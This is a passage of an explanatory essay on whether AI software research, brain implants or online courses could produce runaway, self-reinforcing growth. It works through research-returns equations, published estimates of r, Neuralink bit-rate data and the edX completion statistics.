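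In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of runaway growth in economic statistics. He reasoned that such growth would require computers and software to substitute easily for workers and other ordinary inputs. If they did so while their prices kept falling, then before growth ran away, productivity growth should speed up, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of that capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and productivity growth had slowed. The two capital shares were rising as predicted, but so slowly that any shift to runaway growth was many decades away.

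Nordhaus states in advance what would count as evidence, which is a strength of his approach. The approach is better at detecting runaway growth across the whole economy than runaway growth that begins inside a few AI companies, which might be well under way before it affected national productivity figures. His data also almost all predate the spread of large language models.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

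A steady growth rate often hides the growing effort needed to sustain it, as it did with computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports the same pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that, across the whole US economy, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that each doubling of research effort produced only about 0.27 of a doubling in productivity. Bloom and colleagues' own central figure was 0.32.

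These numbers are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues re-analysed the data and got 0.25, but they could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. Both series rise so smoothly together that 67 annual figures are only about as informative as three for separating the effect of effort from the effect of harder problems. Research effort is also difficult to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not work out whose research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. The general pattern, in which the same percentage gain takes more and more research effort, is much better established than any exact ratio.

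This pattern is a reason not to extrapolate a technology's growth without considering who does the research. If the number of human researchers stops rising, growth should slow. The case for runaway growth depends on machines adding to the research workforce faster than the problems get harder.

### The feedback test

One question can therefore be put to every technology: does its progress raise the rate of its own further progress, or of progress in AI, and by how much? This is the feedback test. The economist Charles Jones devised an equation in 1995 that makes it precise. Applied to AI software, it reads:

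dS/dt = c × S^(1−β) × L^λ

- *S* is the quality of the software, meaning everything that makes AI better apart from more hardware. One simple way to measure it is by how many AI systems of a given ability a company can run on a fixed amount of compute.
- *L* is the research effort at a given moment, such as the number of people working on the problem.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5 they go only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
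- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, a given research effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as the software gets better.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

When people do all the research, *L* does not depend on *S*. A fixed number of researchers will produce slower and slower percentage growth. If their number grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady exponential growth at λ/β times that rate. Economists call this ratio *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the quality of a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort gives an estimate of *r*.

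Now suppose that AI does all the research, with no human contribution, on a fixed amount of compute. If *S* doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* doubles as well. Replacing *L* with *aS*, where *a* is another constant, gives:

dS/dt = c × a^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with *b* equal to λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* is greater than 1. At exactly 1 the growth is exponential. Below 1 the software keeps improving without limit, but every doubling takes longer than the last. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but other values are not comparable.)

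Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the last if *r* is 0.7, and 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 4.9 months | 4 months | 3.5 months |
| First ten doublings together | 121 months | 40 months | 23 months |
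| Next ten doublings together | 969 months | 40 months | 6 months |
| All further doublings | No end | No end | Complete about 31 months from the start |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. All three cases reach that point, but the second thousandfold improvement takes 81 years at 0.7 and six months at 1.2. The first two doublings take only about six weeks longer in the slow case than in the fast one.

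The threshold determines whether growth speeds up, but not how abruptly. Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and makes the runaway abrupt. The median assumptions in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) amount to a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, which give the same *r* of 1.2. But each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the full series takes nearly ten years instead of 31 months. Early on, such a runaway would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

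A high *r* also cannot produce runaway growth without the link between *S* and *L*. A better artificial hand does not increase the number of engineers designing artificial hands, so progress in them cannot run away, however productive the research is. A partial link raises the threshold. If a doubling of the technology's quality brought only half a doubling of research effort, *r* would have to exceed 2.

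### Why the growth would stop short of infinity

In the worked example with *r* at 1.2, the fiftieth doubling would take about three hours. In that time the AI researchers would have to think of an improvement, test it, train a new system and deploy it. The software would already be a million billion times better than at the start. Long before then, some factor that the equation leaves out would have begun to determine the pace of improvement.

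Ord identifies one such thing, the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, even a day, then only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, and the quantity cannot reach infinity by then, no matter how much each step adds. Growth could still be faster than any exponential. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a mathematical singularity as the normal case for a runaway, although the usual equations make it look like a rare exception.

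Software efficiency presumably has a ceiling too, since a pocket calculator could never run an AI as capable as a top expert. Davidson and Houlden guess that, at the point of full automation, AI software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. In their model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress would accelerate until then and slow from then on, although even a short acceleration could take AI far past human ability.

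Neither limit rules out an intelligence explosion, since, as Chalmers pointed out, one that stopped short of infinity could still leave people far behind.

### Estimates of r for AI software

The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers constantly revise. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing time needed to match them. Their central estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

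Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises this result along with estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision. All four medians were above 1, but each came from comparing a single average rate of progress with the number of people publishing in the field. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight and did not think the evidence for runaway growth was strong.

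Later estimates focus on AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) noted that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every four. Taking the midpoint, it estimated that efficiency doubled every six months. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

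Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because developers can use more efficient training to build more capable systems, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They cut it to 3 because researchers would no longer have a growing supply of compute for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger and larger machines on which to find easy new ideas. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to account for ideas getting harder to find by 2030. Most of these adjustments are educated guesses, and several are larger than the gap between the final figure and the threshold.

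In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found 1.89 for language models when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. When they measured it by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute, they found slightly under 1.

Tadepalli dropped the assumption that AI does all the research. In this model, people keep a shrinking share of the tasks, and growth runs away only if that share shrinks fast enough and the efficiency of running AI rises fast enough. Tadepalli estimated the first condition from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The human share appears to be shrinking comfortably fast, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The second condition corresponds to *r*. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07.

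| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | AI software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
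| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

These values are far above the 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy, so AI software research seems unusually productive. It is unclear whether it is productive enough for runaway growth. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced runaway growth. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the model and on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

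The estimates of *r* could be too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision and from universities, which the usual counts of research effort leave out. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. But if progress also depends on compute for experiments, they calculate that all their estimates should fall to a third of their value, which puts every one below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that if extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute, an *r* above 1 is not enough for runaway growth.

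Several of the estimates also use training efficiency, for which the data are better, in place of the quantity the equation requires. The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the cost of running a system after training, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training it.

All of these figures come from years in which people did most of the research and the supply of researchers and compute grew together. Full automation would suddenly multiply research effort while compute stayed nearly the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside such steady growth among the things economists have yet to measure. For now, the most useful figure would be a better estimate of how quickly leading AI systems are becoming cheaper to run. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty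 about whether the model produces runaway growth. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains produced it, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

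## Prosthetics and brain implants

Progress in prosthetics would pass the feedback test only if the devices made their users better at research or otherwise sped up work on AI. Some engineers and entrepreneurs expect this. They argue that an interface good enough to restore a lost ability can also extend a normal one, and that people with extended minds will develop still better technology, or at least keep pace with intelligent machines.

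### The argument for merging with machines

Kevin Warwick tested early implants on himself, as he recounts in Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*. In 1998 he carried a radio identification chip under his skin, so that lights came on and doors opened as he walked through his building. In 2002 a neurosurgeon implanted an array of electrodes in the median nerve of his left arm, where it stayed for just over three months. The nerve signals that moved his hand could then also move a robot hand. From New York he controlled one in Reading, England, over the internet, and sensors in its fingertips sent back electrical pulses that increased as it gripped harder. An ultrasonic sensor gave him a new and very accurate sense of distance. In another experiment, which Warwick (2008) describes in *Upgrading Humans Via Implants*, he received signals directly from another person's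 nervous system.

These experiments showed that a healthy adult can learn to use a new sense and a distant hand, but not that an implant can improve thinking. Warwick himself said that nobody was doing mental enhancement yet.

He wanted it partly because he feared that intelligent machines would reduce people to second-class citizens. He saw upgrading humans as the only alternative: "if you can't beat them join them". In the 2008 paper he held that someone whose brain is part machine can have abilities far beyond those of people with a human brain alone. He returned to the theme for the 2014 *Ubiquity* symposium, in an essay that Andersen lists as "Human Enhancement—The Way Ahead".

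Elon Musk gives a similar reason for Neuralink, the brain implant company he founded in 2016. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that its long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth interface, since communicating through fingers is "just too slow". Vance writes in *The Merge* that Silicon Valley uses the name "the Merge" for the expected union of human and artificial intelligence. He describes Noland Arbaugh, the paralysed man who received the first Neuralink implant, as having AI fused into his brain. This overstates what the implant does, which is to let Arbaugh move a cursor.

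For the argument to hold, interfaces must take people past the normal human range in abilities that matter for research. The gain must also be large compared with what anyone can already get by using AI through a keyboard.

### From nerve signals to a command

A brain implant that controls a device works in five steps:

1. Electrodes pick up tiny voltage changes close to neurons. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands movement.
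2. Electronics separate the neurons' signals from background noise. The signals are brief electrical pulses called spikes.
3. A decoder estimates what the person is trying to do. The decoder is a program that has learned which patterns of spikes go with which intended movements, usually from recordings of the person attempting movements on request.
4. A computer turns the estimate into a command, such as a cursor movement, a letter, a spoken word or the motion of a robotic arm.
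5. The person sees or hears the result and corrects it. Some systems also stimulate the brain or nerves to produce a sense of touch, which Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes has improved people's control of a robotic arm.

Users learn too. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), participants begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. The recorded signals drift over time, so a decoder becomes less accurate and the user has to recalibrate it.

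Limb prostheses use the same chain or a shorter version of it. Most powered artificial hands use electrodes on the skin to read the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining part of the arm, so they need no brain surgery. For people with paralysis, a brain implant can control a robotic arm or a sleeve that stimulates their own muscles. A simple interface distinguishes only a few commands, such as "left" or "stop". Jiang explains that a higher-capacity interface can estimate the path, speed and force of a movement and the shape of a grasp, so the user can adjust the movement while making it. One Neuralink participant has fed himself with a robotic arm.

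### What the trials have achieved

The leading speech result comes from one person, Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used an implant for two years without researchers present, producing 2 million words at 56 words a minute, and that he works full time. The 99% accuracy comes from controlled tests rather than everyday conversation, and results from one participant cannot show how well the device would work for others. Still, two years of independent use is strong evidence that such an implant can be practical outside a laboratory.

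Typing implants have also improved. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports on two participants who tried to move their paralysed fingers as if typing, while an AI model predicted the letters. The faster of the two, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6% of words.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when US regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Such a trial is meant to provide the main evidence that a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Until then, the implant remains experimental. In October 2026 the company reported a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. Łysoń (2026) adds in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy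 ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that six participants set personal bests.

Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling devices and restoring speech, and an upcoming trial for restoring vision. The company has so far tried restoring vision in a blind cat. All of its human trials are for people with an impairment.

### How fast the interfaces are improving

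The simplest measure of progress is the number of electrodes. Warwick's 2002 implant was an early example of a type with about 100 electrodes, which researchers later used in the brains of paralysed people. Neuralink's device has more than 1,000 (Fortune, 2024). That is roughly a tenfold increase in 22 years, or a doubling about every six and a half years.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown at nearly the same pace. In *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011), the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

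The number of recorded neurons doubles every seven years, which is steady exponential growth but very slow by the standards of computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, it would grow about 16,000-fold in seven years. Neither neuron counts nor training compute measures ability, so the comparison does not mean that AI improves thousands of times faster. But it does make better electrodes seem unlikely to let people keep pace with AI.

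Bits per second more closely measure what a user can do. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys 10 bits. Someone who does that correctly once a second communicates at 10 bits per second. These tests usually deduct wrong choices from the total.

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford study in which the best of three participants reached 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached 9.51 in July 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* The latest record is 11.32, so the rate has doubled about every six years since 2017. It has risen only 19% since July 2024, and at that pace the next doubling would take about nine years. In 2024, Musk predicted that the company would exceed the record by orders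 of magnitude in the coming years, and suggested a figure of 100.

A few records from different people are too few to establish a slowdown, and Łysoń warns that laboratories measure bits per second in different ways. Even with an ordinary mouse, Neuralink puts the average for able-bodied users at 8 to 10 bits per second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4. An implant user who scored 9 would be average by the first standard and far above normal by the second.

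Adding electrodes seems to help a great deal at first and much less later. Arbaugh set his 2024 record after most of his threads had come loose, with about 15% of his electrodes working, or roughly 150. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, yet the record has risen by less than a fifth.

Jiang's explanation is that "bandwidth" often refers to three different quantities. An interface can record a certain amount of neural activity, a decoder can extract a smaller amount of useful information from it, and the person can deliberately express a smaller amount still. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports more than 200 bits per second for its implant, 10 to 20 times the rates in Neuralink's and similar clinical trials. That figure measures what the device can transmit, and nobody has shown that a person could use the implant to deliberately express 200 bits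 per second.

### The ten-bit limit

Zheng and Meister argue that no interface will achieve anything like that, because people think too slowly to need it. They estimate the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, based on how many actions a person can choose among in a given time. A skilled typist copying a text produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

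Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second. Competitors spend roughly as long studying the cube as turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, studying should take far less time. Memory champions who learn the order of a pack of cards take in about 18 bits per second.

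The senses collect about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think the brain discards nearly all of this because it pursues only one line of thought or action at a time. People feel their inner life is much richer than their speech because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, although they will think only one. Zheng and Meister call this feeling "the Musk illusion". They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain implant, because they predict he would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

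Putting the implants on the typist's scale, at five characters to a word and one bit to a character, gives these rates:

| Way of producing text | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier handwriting implant | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Typing implant | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| UC Davis speech implant | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
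| Skilled typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Recommended speed for narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Cursor records are much higher because the tests treat every square as equally likely, while the letters of a sentence are partly predictable. Researchers use language to share ideas, and the best implant discussed here still produces it less than half as fast as a skilled typist.

Several people have challenged the ten-bit estimate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the figure as contested but reports the same distinction between deliberate thought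 and the control of movement. The criticism matters for artificial limbs but does little to support the merger argument, which depends on deliberate thought.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics argues for faster implants while accepting that decisions are slow. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. An implant must also record in detail to recover even a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could tell a robot to bring a drink to their lips, but Angle replies that people want to control the movement themselves. His company sells high-capacity implants, so he has an interest in the conclusion,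 but these are good reasons to build them. He also concedes that the low rate of decisions undermines the idea of implants as a way to transcend the body, since the mind seems to be slower than the body.

The figure of ten bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister also list 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages, measured differently, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Even a limit of 50 would allow only a fivefold improvement on a skilled typist, far short of the thousandfold improvements that a merger with AI seems to require.

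Jiang raises the better objection that all these measurements come from people using natural bodies, so a faster stream of plans could exist in the brain without showing in behaviour. Jiang doubts this, partly because the rhythms of mammalian brains have stayed much the same while brain volume grew several thousandfold, which is indirect evidence suggesting that the brain's timing is tied to the body's. A more practical difficulty is that a decoder that reads further into the brain also picks up words the person considered and rejected. The person has to confirm which words to send, and can do that only at the speed of deliberate choice.

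The ten-bit argument is also limited because bits count distinctions without measuring their value. A mathematician may think for a month and then write down one short, decisive idea. A faster connection would save almost none of that month, but an implant that improved the thinking might save a lot of it, and Zheng and Meister's argument doesn't rule that out. Musk's version of the merger, however, relies on a faster connection.

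### Restoring an ability and exceeding the norm

Nearly all the results so far restore abilities lost to disease or injury. An implant that restored normal speech to every user who had lost it would be a medical triumph, but it would not raise the upper limit of human ability.

A few cases do go beyond normal human ability. Warwick's ultrasonic sense was new to humans. In the podcast, Warwick says that the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born colour-blind and hears colours through an antenna, now tells colours apart better than Warwick can. If Neuralink's figures are right, its best participants control a cursor slightly better than the average person does with a mouse. So these devices can enhance abilities as well as restore them, and Warwick may be right that healthy people will want enhancement once the surgery seems safe, as happened with laser eye surgery. But none of these abilities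 helps much with research.

Some people hope to speed up learning by loading skills directly into the brain. Jiang argues that this would fail for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size and strength of their hands, on hearing, and on years of correcting errors, so copying one brain's pattern of activity into another would not transfer it. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could ever transfer facts or concepts, which would matter much more to an engineer than physical skills.

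To support the merger argument, a trial would have to show that healthy researchers with implants do clearly better work than similar colleagues who use the same AI systems through a screen and keyboard. No trial described here attempts this comparison.

### Whether progress feeds back on itself

Prosthetics do have one feedback loop, based on user data. Participants have used Neuralink's implants for more than 50,000 hours, and the company trained a model on the recordings to turn noisy, drifting signals into stable ones. Some users now calibrate once a week instead of every day. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that a model moved from one participant to another beat the second person's existing decoder, even though the company kept 99% of the model's learned settings fixed. Each user's data can therefore make the device somewhat better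 for the next user, which should attract more users and produce more data.

The loop is real but weak, since the cursor record rose by only 9% with the new model. Runaway growth would also require better quality to increase research effort, but more data doesn't give the company more researchers. Decoding has a ceiling too, because a perfect decoder could do no better than reproduce what the user intended.

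Implant users could create a second feedback loop by contributing to the field themselves. Harrell works full time, and Arbaugh has gone back to studying neuroscience. People like them know things about living with an implant that its engineers do not. But each implant restores the working capacity of one person, and a few dozen people are a tiny addition to the world's researchers.

The influence of AI on prosthetics is far stronger. Decoders are machine-learning systems, and recent ones borrow methods from language models. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. The model improved performance on eight decoding tasks. Better decoders can help people who already have implants, without another operation. Rapid progress in brain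 implants may therefore reflect rapid progress in AI, but it is weak evidence of a separate route to superhuman intelligence.

Even much faster progress in AI would speed up only part of this work. Jiang lists limited coverage of the brain, weak signals and poor long-term stability among the remaining problems, and solving them takes new hardware, surgery and willing patients. AI might help design an electrode that lasts twenty years in the brain, but confirming that it lasts that long could still take close to twenty years.

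## Massive open online courses

A single MOOC can reach a million people, while a brain implant requires surgery and helps one patient at a time, so open courses look like a much quicker way to add to human ability. They would pass the feedback test if their students noticeably sped up AI research and better AI then helped the courses train even more such people.

### Three ways the courses could matter

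The simplest argument is that more trained minds produce more ideas. Some students of open courses become AI researchers, who build better AI, which improves the teaching. The closest published version of this argument is about AI tutors. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) propose a process they call "recursive human self-improvement". It requires that a teaching technology improve people's abilities, that these people then become better at using the technology, and that their better use lead to consistent further gains. They cite Good and Vinge, but unlike Good, they define a singularity as an irreversible split in intellectual ability between people who embrace a technology and people who do not.

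A second argument is based on learners' data. MOOC platforms log what students watch, click and answer, and a company could use the logs to train a machine that teaches. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, called MOOCs "massive online honeypots" for data in a 2017 talk on the site Hack Education. She meant it as a warning, and she saw little artificial intelligence in the companies' products at the time. The companies are hopeful about using the data. When Coursera completed its merger with its rival Udemy in 2026, it said it would use "learning signals" from more than 290 million learners to build more adaptive products. Neither Watters nor Coursera connects this data to a Singularity.

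The third possibility is that networked learners become a collective intelligence, which extends what Vinge wrote about Usenet. The Canadian educators George Siemens and Stephen Downes came closer to that possibility in 2008 with the course that gave MOOCs their name. According to their theory, connectivism, knowledge lies in the connections of a network, and their students learned partly by linking their own blogs and discussions. But connectivism is a theory of how people learn, and it can be true even if no class becomes more intelligent than its best member.

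### From the AI laboratory to the online classroom

Machine learning researchers founded the best-known MOOC companies. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig opened their Stanford course on artificial intelligence to anyone online, and about 160,000 people signed up. Andrew Ng opened his machine learning course in the same term. The next year Thrun launched the company Udacity, Ng and Daphne Koller launched Coursera, and Harvard and MIT founded edX. Thrun, Ng and Koller were all AI professors at Stanford, and Thrun had also led Google's self-driving car project.

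Watters describes a ride that Thrun gave a group of guests in one of Google's cars in December 2012. She came away thinking that the cars and the courses shared the idea that machine learning can map the best route along roads or through a syllabus, given enough data about how people travel. She doubted that learning works like that. Thrun's connection to both helps to explain why people mention these technologies together, but the influence Watters describes runs from AI to education. Her account gives no reason to think that the courses advanced AI in return.

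In 2012, Thrun told *Wired* that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity had a chance of being one of them. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) reports that Koller described Coursera's plan as a "blue ocean strategy", which meant finding new customers instead of competing for existing ones. The company would offer free courses to people who had no access to a good university and earn money from the minority who paid for certificates.

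An early test with ordinary students went badly. In January 2013, San José State University and Udacity began offering three mathematics and statistics courses for credit, at $150 each. No more than about half the students in any course passed, well below the usual rate on campus, and the university paused the project that July. The comparison was unfair to Udacity because the online classes included school pupils and people who had already failed the same material. Pass rates rose sharply in the summer term, when many of the students already had degrees. But online courses can enlarge the pool of trained people only if they can teach students like those who struggled.

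### What the records of edX show

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to May 2018, covering 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. Just over half of the people who registered for a course never opened it. Completion, meaning a passing grade, depended heavily on who was taking the course.

| Year | All who opened the course | Those who said they meant to finish | Those who paid for a certificate |
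|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 50% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46% |

The first column understates the courses' success, since many people open a free course out of curiosity and take what they want from it. Even at these rates, learners completed courses about 293,000 times over the five years. But fewer than one in five of those who meant to finish did so, and their completion rate did not improve after 2014–15.

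The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and then fell by half. Of the people who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another course the following year, compared with 10% of those who first registered in 2016–17 (the paper's main text gives 7%, but its learner counts give 10%). In 2017–18, people in the most developed group of countries on the United Nations' index received 69% of certificates, while people in the least developed group received only 298 certificates.

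The 5.63 million learners spent about 48 million hours in the courses, an average of 8.5 hours each, far less than the years it takes to train a researcher. A network that loses nine-tenths of its newcomers within a year is also unlikely to become a collective mind. Usenet helped system administrators because people who knew the answers stayed and replied to new questions. MOOC students mostly work through the same exercises separately, so adding students doesn't help them solve harder problems.

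The Harvard Gazette (2020) describes an experiment to raise course completion in which seven universities followed a quarter of a million edX students through about 250 courses. The researchers gave students short surveys at the start, some of which helped them plan their study. They expected medium to large effects, but the results disappointed them. A platform with so many students can run experiments more easily than any university, yet the experiments produced no steady improvement in the teaching.

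### The turn to paid training

MOOC providers moved toward paid courses and degrees. Udacity partnered with Georgia Tech in 2013 to offer an online master's degree, and by October 2018 all the large providers had similar plans. EdX began charging for material that had been free. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cited a $22,000 online MBA from the University of Illinois as typical of the new products, which suited people who already had an education and some money. They concluded that MOOCs would support existing universities in particular niches without transforming them.

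That forecast has held up well. Coursera and Udemy together had revenue of more than $1.5 billion in 2025 and have 18,000 organisations as customers. Reuters' *Coursera va supprimer des emplois dans le cadre de la restructuration* (2026) reported job cuts at the merged company in July. finanzen.at's *Coursera* (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $377 million, about the same annual rate as in 2025. Demand from businesses was moving from general course material towards skills that an employer can verify.

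EdX now belongs to the education company 2U, which went through a financial reorganisation in 2024. 2U (2026) says that edX reaches more than 100 million people with over 5,300 programmes, and describes its main opportunity as training for workplaces that use AI. According to 2U, people have been able to search the edX catalogue from inside ChatGPT since May 2026. The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity in 2024.

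Online courses have become a large business that serves many people, but their growth is steady at most. AI now shapes what course companies sell and how customers find it. The courses' influence on AI depends mainly on how many researchers they add to the field.

### What ten per cent more researchers would do

Ng's machine learning course has had millions of enrolments, and some of those people surely work in AI today. It is hard to know how many would have entered the field anyway, since most MOOC learners live in rich countries and have other ways to study. It would be generous to assume that open courses raised the number of AI researchers by 10%.

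If research output also rises with the square root of labour (λ = 0.5 in the research equation), research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.1, or about 5%. An advance that would have taken twelve months then takes about eleven and a half.

The 5% gain in research speed happens only once. To speed research up by another 5%, the courses would have to add a further 10% to a workforce that is already larger. Even the first gain fades, because the extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the technology stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If returns to research effort (*r*) are 1.2 and AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, both within the range of published estimates, the lead stops growing at about 12%, or roughly one month of progress, which is still valuable.

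A feedback loop would require faster AI research to produce more researchers in turn. If every 10% gain in research speed improved the courses enough to add another 1% to the workforce, the first 5% gain would add 0.5% more researchers, who would speed research up by another 0.25%. Each round would be a twentieth of the size of the one before, and the total gain would be less than 5.3%. Growth would run away only if each round were at least as large as the last. Each round would also take several years, because people have to study before they can do research.

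Averages may understate what the courses achieve, since a few exceptional people make a large share of discoveries. In 2012 Battushig Myanganbayar, a fifteen-year-old in Mongolia, earned a perfect score in MIT's first online course on circuits, and he later studied at MIT. Finding people like him could do far more for science than producing another thousand average graduates. This is probably the best argument that open courses could speed up research, but it describes a one-time gain, because overlooked talent can be discovered only once.

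### Whether AI tutors change the answer

MOOCs gave everyone the same lectures. LearnVector's *A new AI company from Andrew Ng* says that online courses widened where people could learn, but that how they learn stayed much as it had been for centuries. Ng founded LearnVector in 2026 to give each learner a personal AI guide. *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m* (Dina, 2026) reports that Coursera invested $100 million for a third of the company. The first products are due in early 2027. There is no evidence yet on how well they teach, but two trials in 2026 tested the general idea.

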